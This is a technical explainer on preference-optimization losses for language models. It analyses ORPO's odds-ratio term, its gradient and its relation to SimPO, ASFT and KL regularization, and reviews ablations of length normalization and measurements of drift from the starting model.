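In Hugging Face's common implementation, the *ORPO Trainer* documentation uses "beta" for λ, and the "rewards" that the program logs are log P multiplied by λ, not log odds. Both quantities rank the two responses in a pair in the same order, but the gap between the responses differs in size.

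Without the division by length, the odds would equal the probability in ordinary computer arithmetic. The chosen response in the example has 100 tokens, so its total probability is e^−60, or about 10^−26, which is too small to make a difference when subtracted from 1. L_OR would then become the preference term of CPO with β = 1. *LLM Post-Training* (2025), a survey, presents ORPO's odds ratio as π(y_j|x)/π(y_k|x), a plain ratio of probabilities, but the odds ratio reduces to this only without the length normalization that ORPO applies.

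Normalization also means that the odds no longer have their usual meaning. Hong and colleagues interpret odds of k as the model being k times more likely to generate the response than not. In the example the odds are 1.22, yet the model would produce that exact response about once in 10^26 attempts. The values of P also don't add up to one over all responses. Two responses to the same prompt can both have a P of 0.9, and a model that picks each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 gives every response a P of 1/32,000, although there are vastly more than 32,000 possible responses.

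### Gaps in odds and gaps in probability

Write P_w and P_l for the values of P for the chosen and the rejected response. How much the odds matter depends on how large these values are:

| P_w | P_l | Gap in log P | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.70 |

At low P, 1 − P is close to 1 for both responses, so the log-odds gap is nearly the same as the log-probability gap. At high P, most of the log-odds gap comes from the 1 − P terms. For example, going from P = 0.8 to 0.9 halves 1 − P, which alone adds log 2 ≈ 0.69 to the log-odds gap.

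The log odds rise by 1/(1 − P) for each unit of log P. SimPO multiplies the gap in log P by a fixed β, so the odds-ratio term behaves like SimPO with a β that depends on the probabilities. This β is close to 1 for improbable responses, 2 at P = 0.5 and 10 at P = 0.9. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao and colleagues turned the resemblance into a bound:

L_OR ≤ −log σ((log P_w − log P_l)/(1 − P_l))

The right-hand side is SimPO's loss with β = 1/(1 − P_l) and no margin. For P_w = 0.9 and P_l = 0.8, this β is 5 and SimPO's scaled log-probability gap is 0.59, while the true log-odds gap is 0.81. The bound holds for every pair because the log odds are a convex function of log P, and a convex function never falls below its tangent. Zhao and colleagues assume that the model already ranks the pair correctly, which isn't needed for the bound.

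### The gradient

To differentiate the log odds, write them as log P − log(1 − P). Since ∇P = P ∇log P,

∇log(1 − P) = −(P/(1 − P)) ∇log P

and subtracting this from ∇log P gives

∇log odds = ∇log P / (1 − P)

The derivative of −log σ(g) is −σ(−g). When g is the log of the odds ratio OR, σ(−g) equals 1/(1 + OR), so

∇L_OR = −δ [∇log P_w/(1 − P_w) − ∇log P_l/(1 − P_l)], with δ = 1/(1 + OR)

A descent step moves against the gradient, so it raises P_w and lowers P_l. δ shrinks as the ranking improves, as does the weight in DPO's gradient.

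The ORPO paper gives this formula without the leading minus sign. Its derivation starts from log σ instead of −log σ, so the result is the negative of the loss gradient. Gradient descent with the printed formula would make the rejected response more probable. The error does not affect training, because the software computes the gradient directly from the loss. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula with the correct sign.

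The denominators amplify the gradient when the likelihood is high, since 1/(1 − P) is 1.05 at P = 0.05 and 10 at P = 0.9. Hong and colleagues mistakenly write that this happens when the likelihood is low, but in their next sentence they correctly say that the factor speeds up adaptation to the chosen responses as their likelihood increases.

Multiplying δ by each factor gives the full weights on the two log-probabilities:

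| P_w | P_l | Upward weight, chosen | Downward weight, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 6.9 |

SimPO always gives the two average log-probabilities equal weight, whereas ORPO does so only when P is low. When P is high, ORPO puts more weight on whichever response is already more probable. If that is the rejected response, the update mainly lowers its probability.

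The SFT term adds a weight of 1 to the chosen response, and λ scales every entry in the table. At λ = 0.1, the first pair has an upward weight of 1.05 and a downward weight of 0.05. Hong and colleagues chose this λ for Mistral, so ORPO there is mostly SFT, which fits their aim of a minor penalty on the rejected style.

"ORPO: Monolithic Preference Optimization without Reference Model" compares three values of λ by training Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preference pairs for general instructions. At λ = 0.1, the chosen responses became more probable, but the rejected ones did not become less probable. At 0.5, the chosen responses became more probable and the rejected ones less probable. At 1.0, both became less probable while the gap between them grew. Both terms of the loss push up the probability of the chosen response, so its fall is presumably a side effect of pushing down rejected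 responses that share phrasing with it and depend on the same model parameters. On OPT-350M, λ = 1.0 lowered the probability of only the rejected responses, so the outcome depends on the model and the data as well as on λ. The Mistral model trained with λ = 1.0 was worse than the one trained with 0.1 at extraction, math and reasoning, but better at open-ended tasks such as roleplay.

### Odds against probability ratios

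Hong and colleagues use odds instead of the simpler −log σ(log P_w − log P_l) because, they argue, a probability ratio suppresses the rejected responses too strongly when SFT happens at the same time. They sampled 50,000 pairs of probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1 and found that the log odds ratio had a wider spread than the log probability ratio multiplied by a β of 0.2 or 1. A given difference in probability thus tends to produce a larger gap in log odds, so a milder contrast between the responses is enough to make the loss small.

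The spread is largely a matter of scale. For uniform random probabilities, the standard deviation is 2.57 for the log odds ratio and 1.41β for the log probability ratio. A β of 1.8 would make them equal, and SimPO uses 2 or more. One can also calculate how low P_l must go for the gap to reach 2, which brings the loss on the pair down to 0.13:

| P_w | P_l, probability ratio, β = 1 | P_l, probability ratio, β = 2 | P_l, odds ratio |
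|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.007 |

At P_w = 0.9, the odds ratio allows a much milder contrast than the probability ratio does. At 0.5, a probability ratio with β = 2 allows a milder contrast than the odds ratio, and at 0.05 the odds ratio is no milder than a probability ratio with β = 1. Hong and colleagues' argument therefore applies to responses to which the model already assigns very high probability, which is strange given that their setting is a model that has not yet adapted to the domain.

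They also compared the two ratios by training on UltraFeedback. With the probability ratio, the average log-probability of the rejected responses soon fell below −4, whereas with the odds ratio this happened only after the model had begun to overfit. However, both runs used the same hyperparameters even though the two losses differ in scale, and the comparison does not cover the quality of the resulting models.

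In a better-controlled test, Gorbatovski and colleagues multiplied the log odds by a factor β, as DPO and SimPO do with their scores. They tuned β for each of eight losses, and the learning rate for nearly all of them. They found no consistent difference between scores based on odds and scores based on likelihood ratios. The best β for ORPO was 0.5 for summarization and between 0.2 and 0.7 for following instructions. Because these values are below 1, they shrink the log-odds gap, so the gap's width is unlikely to be the advantage.

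All of these runs followed a separate SFT stage, whereas Hong and colleagues argue for using odds in training that combines SFT with preference learning. Odds might still help there, but the only direct evidence is one comparison without tuning.

### The identity with ASFT

Gorbatovski and colleagues also relate ORPO to a loss that treats the two responses separately. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ASFT*, wanted to train on absolute likelihoods instead of on a comparison. Their alignment term is

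L_sep = −log σ(log odds(y_w|x)) − log σ(−log odds(y_l|x))

The logistic function undoes the log odds: σ(log(P/(1 − P))) = P, and with a minus sign inside, the result is 1 − P. Hence

L_sep = −log P_w − log(1 − P_l)

This is the standard loss for a yes-or-no classifier, where the right answer is "yes" for the chosen response and "no" for the rejected one. Wang and colleagues write it with π(y|x), but it should use the length-normalized P. The probability of a whole response is so small that log(1 − π) is practically zero, so the rejected responses would have no effect.

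The same steps work for ORPO. Since σ(log OR) = OR/(1 + OR),

σ(log OR) = P_w(1 − P_l) / S, with S = P_w(1 − P_l) + P_l(1 − P_w)

Taking the negative logarithm gives

L_OR = −log P_w − log(1 − P_l) + log S = L_sep + log S

If two independent coins land heads with probabilities P_w and P_l, S is the probability that exactly one of them lands heads. S therefore cannot exceed 1, so log S ≤ 0 and L_OR ≤ L_sep. Adding the SFT term to both sides shows that ORPO's loss is never larger than ASFT's at the same λ. Gorbatovski and colleagues state the bound for P_w + P_l ≤ 1, but it holds without that condition. For example, with P_w = 0.9 and P_l = 0.8, S is 0.26, L_sep is 1.71 and L_OR is 0.37.

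They draw two conclusions that go further than the algebra supports. One is that minimizing ASFT's loss automatically minimizes ORPO's. Both losses are smallest when P_w = 1 and P_l = 0, but before that point an upper bound on the loss can fall while the ranking gets worse. If P_w rises from 0.05 to 0.5 and P_l from 0.04 to 0.5, L_sep falls from 3.04 to 1.39, but L_OR rises from 0.58 to 0.69 because the model no longer prefers the chosen response.

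The algebra does not support the other conclusion, that ORPO's separate SFT term may be redundant because L_OR already contains −log P_w. The log S term largely cancels −log P_w. L_OR depends only on the odds ratio, so it hardly changes if both probabilities fall tenfold, from 0.05 and 0.04 to 0.005 and 0.004, while the SFT term rises from 3.0 to 5.3. Gorbatovski and colleagues do have an experimental reason to make SFT a separate stage, because ORPO scored higher when they ran SFT first and then trained on L_OR alone.

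The two losses have very different gradients. L_sep always gives log P_w an upward weight of 1, even if the model already ranks the pair correctly, and gives log P_l a downward weight equal to the rejected response's odds. When P_w = 0.05 and P_l = 0.04, these weights are 1 and 0.04, so ASFT is little more than extra SFT. Wang and colleagues describe its updates as balanced, but they compare the gradients with respect to the probabilities themselves, whose sizes are 1/P_w and 1/(1 − P_l). These are equal only when P_w + P_l = 1, and in this example they are 20 and 1.04.

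Multiplying the odds of both responses by the same factor also leaves L_OR unchanged, but changes L_sep. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that losses like ASFT's waste some of a model's capacity on shifting all the scores for a prompt up or down, which doesn't affect the ranking.

### The relation to KL regularization

L_OR is a Bradley–Terry loss whose implicit reward is the log odds of P. DPO's reward comes from solving the KL-regularized objective, and the maximum-entropy proof provides the corresponding derivation for CPO's preference term. Gorbatovski and colleagues note that the log-odds score has no such derivation and that it does not follow naturally from any known reinforcement learning objective.

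One can work backward from the log odds to an objective by subtracting a penalty Ω_y(π(y|x)) for every response from the expected reward, with Ω_y chosen so that its derivative is the log odds. For one-token responses, this penalty is π log π + (1 − π) log(1 − π), the negative entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability π. For longer responses, it has no simple interpretation. The same construction works for any score that rises with π, so it doesn't justify choosing odds in particular.

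It does show what the odds-ratio term would lead to on its own. With a maximum length and enough data, the log odds equal r(x, y) − c(x), where r is the true Bradley–Terry reward and c(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the policy gives

π(y|x) = σ(r(x, y) − c(x))^|y|

When P is small, σ(r − c) is close to exp(r − c), which is SimPO's optimal policy with β = 1 and γ = 0. This expression has no term for the starting model.

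Only the SFT term holds the policy near anything. Let p_w be the distribution from which the chosen responses come. Without the division by length, the SFT loss is

−E[log π(y_w|x)] = KL(p_w‖π) + H(p_w)

The entropy H(p_w) does not depend on the policy, so minimizing this loss minimizes the KL divergence from the data to the policy, often called the forward KL. The KL penalty in RLHF, KL(π‖π_ref), has a different target, the starting model, and the opposite direction, since it averages over text sampled from the policy. The SFT term averages over text in the dataset, so it affects other text only indirectly.

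Dividing by length changes the target slightly because it weights each response by 1/|y_w|. If a prompt has two equally common chosen responses, of 100 and 200 tokens, the SFT term is lowest when the shorter one has probability 2/3 and the longer one 1/3.

The difference in target matters from the first step. At the start of training, a KL penalty and its gradient are both zero. The SFT term immediately moves the model toward the chosen responses, and the further these are from what the model would write, the more it has to change. Hong and colleagues intend this for ORPO because they start from pretrained models without instruction training, and staying close to such a model would defeat the purpose. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao and colleagues classify the SFT term as regularization, which is fair if this is understood as regularization toward the data. The two targets are similar only if the chosen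 responses resemble the starting model's own output.

The SFT term also changes what the reward means. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, each one token long, and 70 percent of judges prefer the first. Minimizing L_OR alone gives a log-odds gap of 0.85, which is the log-odds of a 70 percent preference. Minimizing the SFT term alone gives the first response a probability of 0.7, the rate at which judges choose it, and the gap is then 1.69. At λ = 0.1, the full loss is lowest at a probability of 0.68 and a gap of 1.48, which corresponds to an 81 percent preference under the Bradley–Terry model.

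## Ablation experiments on response length

Several teams have tested what length normalization does by removing it from reference-free losses or adding it to DPO.

### Why a summed log-probability makes length matter

Suppose a chosen response has 300 tokens, a rejected one has 200, and the model gives both an average log-probability of −1 per token. The totals are −300 and −200, so the chosen response starts 100 behind purely because it is longer. If the rejected response's total stayed the same, training would have to raise the chosen response's average to −0.67 to match it, which means raising a typical token's probability from 0.37 to 0.51. Meng and colleagues argue that this forces the model to inflate the probabilities of long text, which increases the risk of degenerate output.

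When the chosen response is the shorter one, its summed log-probability starts 100 higher than that of the rejected response. With β = 0.1, the pair's weight in the gradient is about 0.00005, so it has almost no effect on training. The original pair, in which the chosen response is longer, has a weight close to 1. With a summed loss, the model therefore learns mostly from pairs in which the judge chose the longer response.

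Meng and colleagues plotted the gap in average log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses in each UltraFeedback training pair against their difference in length. SimPO widened the gap at every length difference. After training without length normalization, the gap was negative when the chosen response was shorter, as expected if training had neglected those pairs.

Summing log-probabilities over a response also magnifies small changes in each token's probability. If every token in a 300-token response becomes 1 percent more probable, the whole response becomes about 20 times as probable. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* therefore uses length-normalized probabilities in its penalty on changes in total probability.

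### Removing normalization from SimPO

Meng and colleagues ran their ablation on two versions of Mistral 7B. For Mistral-Base, they fine-tuned the pretrained model on chat data, then trained it on UltraFeedback's own preference pairs, whose responses come from other models. For Mistral-Instruct, they started from a released chat model, sampled five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and used PairRM, a small reward model, to select the best and worst as the pair. The table gives length-controlled (LC) and raw AlpacaEval 2 win rates in percent.

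| Training | Base, LC | Base, raw | Instruct, LC | Instruct, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4 | 6.2 | 17.1 | 14.7 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 12.5 | 26.8 | 24.9 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 20.8 | 32.1 | 34.8 |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8 | 14.3 | 30.9 | 34.2 |
| SimPO without normalization | 11.9 | 13.2 | 19.1 | 19.7 |

Removing normalization lowers SimPO's length-controlled win rate by 9.6 and 13.0 points, far more than removing the margin does, and puts it below DPO's. The standard deviations are only about 1 point. Liu, Liu and Cohan's best run with summed log-probabilities, also on a Mistral 7B model, reached a similar 12.84.

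Although the unnormalized models wrote long, repetitive text, their answers were not always longer than SimPO's on average. AlpacaEval 2 counts characters and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions, counts tokens:

| Model | Benchmark | SimPO | Without normalization | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | AlpacaEval 2 | 1,868 | 2,345 | +26% |
| Mistral-Base | Arena-Hard | 699 | 851 | +22% |
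| Mistral-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 2,193 | 2,067 | −6% |
| Mistral-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 539 | 679 | +26% |

On AlpacaEval 2, the Mistral-Instruct model trained without length normalization wrote slightly shorter answers but still scored 13 points lower, so excess length cannot explain the drop. The raw win rate also fell for Mistral-Base, even though this metric does not correct for the judge's bias toward long answers. The quality of the answers must have declined in both cases.

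Dividing by length also changes the scale of the reward, which weakens the ablation. The paper lists no separate β for the unnormalized models, so a poor choice of scale may account for part of the drop in performance. CPO provides a partial check because it uses the same summed log-probabilities, and Meng and colleagues tuned its β between 0.01 and 0.1. It scored 9.8 on Mistral-Base and 23.8 on Mistral-Instruct, still well below SimPO. However, CPO's SFT term may also have lowered its scores, since adding such a term to SimPO did so in a separate test on Llama 3.

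### Likelihood and output length

The SimPO paper also measures Spearman's rank correlation between the length of held-out responses and their average log-probability. The correlation is 1 when ranking the responses by either quantity gives the same order, and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. For Mistral-Base, it was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for standard SimPO.

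Meng and colleagues take the correlation of 0.82 as a sign that the unnormalized model exploits length. The correlation does show that training raised the per-token probabilities of long text most, as expected from the arithmetic. But they describe it as a correlation between reward and length, which doesn't fit the unnormalized model, because its reward is the summed log probability and normally falls as a response gets longer. SimPO's correlation of 0.34 is similar to that of the SFT model before preference training, so SimPO neither created nor removed the link between likelihood and length.

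The correlation also does not predict how long a model's outputs are. Meng and colleagues note in a footnote that DPO has a higher correlation than SimPO, yet its outputs are about as long or slightly shorter. On Mistral-Base, DPO's outputs are 21 percent shorter. The correlation describes the probabilities of responses that other models wrote, while output length depends on when the model itself is likely to stop.

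Average lengths on AlpacaEval 2 for all four of their settings give a fuller picture:

| Setting | Starting model | DPO | CPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 914 | 1,477 | 1,827 | 1,475 | 1,868 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 1,676 | 1,808 | 3,245 | 2,022 | 2,193 |
| Llama-3-Base | 1,082 | 1,585 | 2,495 | 1,628 | 1,795 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 1,920 | 1,883 | 2,166 | 1,888 | 1,825 |

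SimPO doubled the length of Mistral-Base's answers and shortened only those of Llama-3-Instruct, by 5 percent. In theory, SimPO's optimal policy includes a penalty for every token, but this evidently did not keep real models' answers short. Length normalization does seem to prevent the extreme lengths that CPO reached in two of the settings.

The claim that SimPO shows "minimal length exploitation" is too generous. Meng and colleagues base it on SimPO's length-controlled win rate being consistently higher than its raw one, but for Mistral-Instruct the length-controlled rate is 32.1 and the raw rate is 34.8. The comparison is also a weak test, because the correction is relative to the length of answers from GPT-4 Turbo, the benchmark's baseline. In their results, the raw rate tends to overtake the corrected one once answers exceed about 2,000 characters, and a model can double the length of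 its answers and still stay below that.

### Normalizing DPO

Comparing DPO with its length-normalized version shows what normalization does on its own. Meng and colleagues tried this after readers asked about it. Together with the earlier ablation, it gives length-controlled win rates for both choices:

| Setting | Reference model | Summed | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | yes | 15.1 | 21.0 |
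| Mistral-Base | no | 11.9 | 21.5 |
| Mistral-Instruct | yes | 26.8 | 21.7 |
| Mistral-Instruct | no | 19.1 | 32.1 |

On Mistral-Base, normalized DPO comes within half a point of SimPO, so normalization alone could account for nearly all of SimPO's advantage over DPO. On Mistral-Instruct, normalization makes DPO worse. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, because UltraFeedback's own pairs have a strong length bias, while the chosen and rejected responses sampled from Mistral-Instruct have similar lengths.

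In both settings, normalization helps more without a reference model than with one, which fits the idea that DPO's log ratio already corrects for part of the effect of length. The effect of the reference model itself is much less consistent. Normalized DPO has no margin, so the fairest comparison is with SimPO at γ = 0. In that comparison, keeping the reference model adds 4.2 points on Mistral-Base and subtracts 9.2 on Mistral-Instruct.

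In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested the same normalized loss, which they call LN-DPO, much more thoroughly. They normalize because the variance of DPO's log ratio grows with length. If each token's contribution were independent, the typical size of the ratio would double between 50 and 200 tokens, and long responses would tend to have the most extreme rewards.

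They trained Phi-3 Medium on a safety dataset, SafeRLHF, and tested it on prompts from another, HH-RLHF. A separate reward model scored the answers. These are the best runs of each method:

| Method | Average length in tokens | Change from DPO | Change in reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 119.8 | | |
| LN-DPO | about 101 | −15.9% | +0.3% |
| SimPO | about 92 | −22.9% | +2.7% |

About two thirds of SimPO's reduction in length appears even with a reference model. The remaining third could come from dropping the reference model, from the margin or from a wider hyperparameter search. Ahrabian and colleagues tried 24 combinations of β and γ for SimPO but only six values of β for LN-DPO and five for DPO, so SimPO had more chances to produce a good run.

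The reduction was also less reliable when the hyperparameters were not the best ones. Among the top quarter of runs, LN-DPO produced more very long answers than DPO. The experiment cut off every answer at 256 tokens, so it could not detect the runaway length that Meng and colleagues saw. It is still the best evidence that normalization by itself shortens outputs, because LN-DPO differs from DPO only in dividing by length and both had a broad hyperparameter search.

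### An explicit price on length

Instead of normalizing, one can charge for length directly. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, add a cost of α per token to the KL-regularized objective:

maximize E[r(x, y) − α|y|] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The steps that lead to DPO now give the reward an extra term:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + α|y| + β log Z(x)

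The resulting loss, called R-DPO, adds α(|y_w| − |y_l|) to the gap between DPO's implicit rewards. If α is 0.01 and the chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the added term is 1, and the pair's weight at the first step is 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. In effect, R-DPO treats part of each preference for a longer response as due to length itself and trains the policy on the rest.

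Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF and on a dataset of Reddit summaries. Chosen responses are only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in HH-RLHF and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. DPO nevertheless produced answers about twice as long on average, and smaller values of β made them longer. R-DPO's answers stayed much closer in length to the SFT model's. At a given β, the differences in win rate between R-DPO and DPO were not statistically significant. But R-DPO with a small β produced answers as long as DPO's at β = 0.5, and its win rates were almost 20 points higher on dialogue and 15 points higher on summaries.

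On HH-RLHF, DPO's win rate peaked within the first tenth of an epoch, by which time its answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's. R-DPO kept improving for two epochs and ended with a higher win rate than DPO and answers almost half as long. Park and colleagues suggest that DPO first learns the easy feature, length, and then fails to learn subtler ones.

They also looked for the source of the extra length in DPO's implicit reward. The reward correlated little or not at all with length on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30 to 46 percent of its variance on the trained models' own answers. They conclude that the reward extrapolates badly to unfamiliar text. However, some of this correlation comes from how the reward is measured. When a token is sampled from the policy, its log ratio to the reference model is positive on average, because that average is a KL divergence.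 Longer samples add up more of these terms, so they would tend to have higher rewards even if the model had no bias toward length. The result still supports the SimPO paper's footnote that a correlation measured on existing responses is a poor guide to what the model will write.

In Meng and colleagues' experiments, R-DPO's answers were 1 to 10 percent shorter than DPO's in all four settings, and shorter than SimPO's in three. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how DPO computes the likelihood so that extra length counts for less, and reports outputs 10 to 40 percent shorter. Both methods show that length can be controlled without dropping the reference model.

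### Does normalization reward cutting responses short?

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) raise the opposite worry in *REFA*. They found that average uncertainty per token (the negative of the average log-probability) fell as responses got longer for Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback. This agrees with the positive correlation that Meng and colleagues found in their SFT model, so the trend is fairly well established.

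Gupta and colleagues derive from it the conjecture that, for some set of coherent responses, making a response longer reduces its average uncertainty. The conjecture is about extending or cutting a single response, but their plot compares different responses, and the long ones may be easier to predict because they contain more stock phrases and lists. The conjecture is also very weak as stated, since a set containing one response would satisfy it.

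A normalized loss falls when the average uncertainty of a rejected response rises. Under the conjecture, this uncertainty rises as the response gets shorter, so shortening rejected responses lowers the loss. The model therefore learns to end them early instead of learning what is wrong with them. The proof uses the chain rule and treats the length of the rejected response as something that training can vary.

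In offline training, the rejected response is fixed text in the dataset, so its length never changes. Training changes only the model's parameters, and through them the probability of each token in that text. The proof would be closer to correct for online training, where the policy generates the responses and so determines their length.

Offline training can still affect length through the end-of-sequence token, which the model generates to end a response. If the software counts this token as part of the response, as it usually does, the loss raises the token's probability at the end of chosen responses and lowers it at the end of rejected ones. Lowering it makes the model less likely to stop where the rejected response did, which is the opposite of truncation.

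Length normalization changes the balance between the push toward stopping where the chosen response ends and the push against stopping where the rejected one ends, because each token's weight is proportional to 1/|y|. If the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 50, the push against stopping is four times as strong as the push toward it, and both favor longer answers. If the chosen response is shorter, both favor shorter answers. The direction therefore depends on the data, and in UltraFeedback chosen responses tend to be longer.

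Training could cause truncation by one indirect route. Lowering the probability of a token in the middle of a rejected response raises the probability of the alternatives, including stopping. This could matter at the end of a sentence, where stopping is already plausible. The algebra does not rule it out, but the lengths reported in the SimPO paper show little sign of it. Answers grew longer in three of the four settings, including by 31 percent on Mistral-Instruct, where the data had little length bias.

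To discourage early stopping, Gupta and colleagues add a penalty to a normalized loss over sets of responses. For each response y to a prompt, it is

λ · P(end of sequence at |y|) · max(0, L − |y|)

where L is the length of the longest response to that prompt. With λ = 0.00005, a response 200 tokens shorter than the longest and a stopping probability of 0.9, the penalty is 0.009. It applies to chosen responses as well as rejected ones, so it partly opposes the main loss whenever a good answer is short.

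An ablation on Mistral-Base varies only λ. Answers on AlpacaEval 2 grew longer as λ increased, and a λ of about 0.00005 gave the best balance of length and win rates. This shows that adjusting the end-of-sequence probability is an effective way to control length, and that longer answers helped this model. It does not show that the model had been truncating bad answers; showing that would require tracking the probability of stopping early in rejected responses during training.

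However, another experiment in the same paper suggests that normalization doesn't generally make models stop too soon. Gupta and colleagues used a regularizer with Llama-3-8B-Instruct that shortens answers by raising the end-of-sequence probability. The length-controlled win rate improved up to λ ≈ 0.1, then fell. If normalization generally made models stop too soon, extra pressure to stop should have lowered the win rate from the start. It seems more likely that each starting model has its own best length. A third regularizer targets a fixed budget of between 128 and 512 tokens, and average length moved toward that target as the regularizer's weight increased.

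### Later ablations

The nearest thing to a replication of the SimPO ablation comes from *AMoPO* (2025), a reference-free method that trains for several objectives at once. It uses newer models, Qwen2.5-Instruct with 7 and 14 billion parameters. These are raw win rates:

| Model | Benchmark | AMoPO | Without normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | AlpacaEval 2 | 58.5 | 40.5 |
| 7B | Arena-Hard | 64.4 | 62.0 |
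| 14B | AlpacaEval 2 | 63.9 | 50.3 |
| 14B | Arena-Hard | 73.4 | 72.0 |

Removing length normalization also lowers scores in *AMoPO*, as it does for SimPO. The drop on AlpacaEval 2 is as large as SimPO's, but the drop on Arena-Hard is small. *AMoPO* does not report output lengths with these scores, so it is unclear whether the unnormalized models wrote longer responses or whether Arena-Hard penalized their responses less.

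*Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025) introduces a method related to SimPO. Models trained with it wrote shorter answers than SimPO models in three settings, but noticeably longer ones on Llama-3-Base. In the paper's ablation on Llama-3-Base, removing average-length normalization made the answers shorter, although the SimPO results suggest it would make them longer.

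In *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) adapt the margin to each preference pair. They normalize log-probabilities by length to stabilize training, but report that their method still improves results without normalization. They also point to a bias that dividing by length does not remove. A stock phrase such as "That's a great question" is probable after almost any prompt, so it raises a response's average log-probability whether or not it helps the user.

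Methods with a reference model again show mixed results. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) found that adding normalization to its loss significantly hurt performance on Arena-Hard and on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions whose answers a judge model grades from 1 to 10. The paper notes that normalization effectively reduces β, the same scale problem that affects the SimPO ablation. Ahrabian and colleagues avoided this problem by searching over higher values of β for LN-DPO (1 to 3.5) than for DPO (0.01 to 0.5).

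### The influence of the data and the judge

Most of these experiments use prompts or pairs from UltraFeedback and score the results with a GPT-4 judge. If the training labels and the judge both favor long answers, a model can learn to write more and score well for it, and readers can't tell from the win rate whether the content is also better. AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's length bias, but Arena-Hard as used here does not. On Mistral-Instruct, CPO wrote answers 48 percent longer than SimPO's on AlpacaEval 2 and 51 percent longer on Arena-Hard. It trailed SimPO by 8.3 points in length-controlled win rate but scored 22.6 to SimPO's 21.0 on Arena-Hard. Meng and colleagues suspect that CPO's longer answers helped it on Arena-Hard, although the two scores' confidence intervals overlap.

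MT-Bench is less useful here because it barely distinguishes the methods. With GPT-4 as the judge, Mistral-Base scored 7.3 both with and without length normalization, while its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 nearly halved when normalization was removed.

The judge is unlikely to explain the large drop in SimPO's ablation, since the unnormalized Mistral-Base model did worse even on the raw win rate, which should have favored its longer answers. The effects of normalizing DPO are smaller, less consistent and more open to doubt. Meng and colleagues attribute them to length bias in the training pairs, but their two settings also used different starting models, different models to write the responses and different methods of labeling the pairs. Training one starting model on two sets of pairs, one matched for length and one not, would test that explanation.

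## Measurements of drift after offline training

Nothing in SimPO's or ORPO's loss limits how far training can move the model from its starting point, so researchers have to measure the distance. They have used the KL divergence from the starting model, the likelihood of the chosen responses, and scores on tests of skills such as mathematics. A model can change very little on one of these measures and a lot on another.

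### What a KL measurement covers

RLHF's KL penalty depends on responses sampled from the policy, so measuring it requires new samples at every checkpoint. Comparing the policy with the reference model on a fixed set of responses takes less compute. Meng and colleagues did this with chosen responses from a held-out part of the preference data.

Fixed responses can miss most of the drift. Suppose that after training a model writes repetitive text 10 percent of the time, that the starting model did so once in a million responses, and that the rest of the output has the same distribution as before. The fixed set contains no repetitive text. Each response in it has become 10 percent less probable, so the average log ratio is log 0.9, or −0.105. But the KL divergence over the model's own samples is

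0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log(0.1/0.000001) = 1.06

If the starting model wrote such text only once in 10^20 responses, the divergence would be 4.3, but the number from the fixed set would still be −0.105. Comparing the two models' next-token distributions along the fixed responses has the same limitation. It detects the small chance of starting to repeat, but the fixed responses contain no positions where the repetition is already under way.

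When the fixed responses are typical samples from the starting model, the average log ratio equals the negative of the forward KL, −KL(π_ref‖π). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) relies on this for models whose SFT stage used the chosen responses. Since a KL divergence is never negative, any change to such a model lowers the average log-probability of those responses. The approximation fits SimPO's Mistral-Base setting less well, because there the SFT stage used separate chat data and other models wrote the chosen responses.

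### SimPO's KL divergence

Meng and colleagues measured the divergence on held-out chosen responses for DPO and SimPO at several values of β, starting from Mistral-Base. They describe SimPO's divergence as reasonably small. Raising β reduced divergence for both methods, but more sharply for DPO.

This may be because DPO, to reach a given reward gap, must change the log ratios by an amount proportional to 1/β, which shrinks toward zero as β grows. SimPO must also correct the pairs that the starting model ranks wrongly. If the chosen response's average log-probability starts 0.3 below the rejected one's, reaching a reward gap of γ = 1 requires a change of 0.3 + 1/β. That is 0.8 at β = 2 and 0.4 at β = 10, and it stays above 0.3 for any β.

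In this setting, a smaller β could raise the AlpacaEval 2 score despite the higher divergence from the starting model. Meng and colleagues suggest that staying close to a weak starting model may not help. On Llama-3-Instruct, a large β such as 10 worked better.

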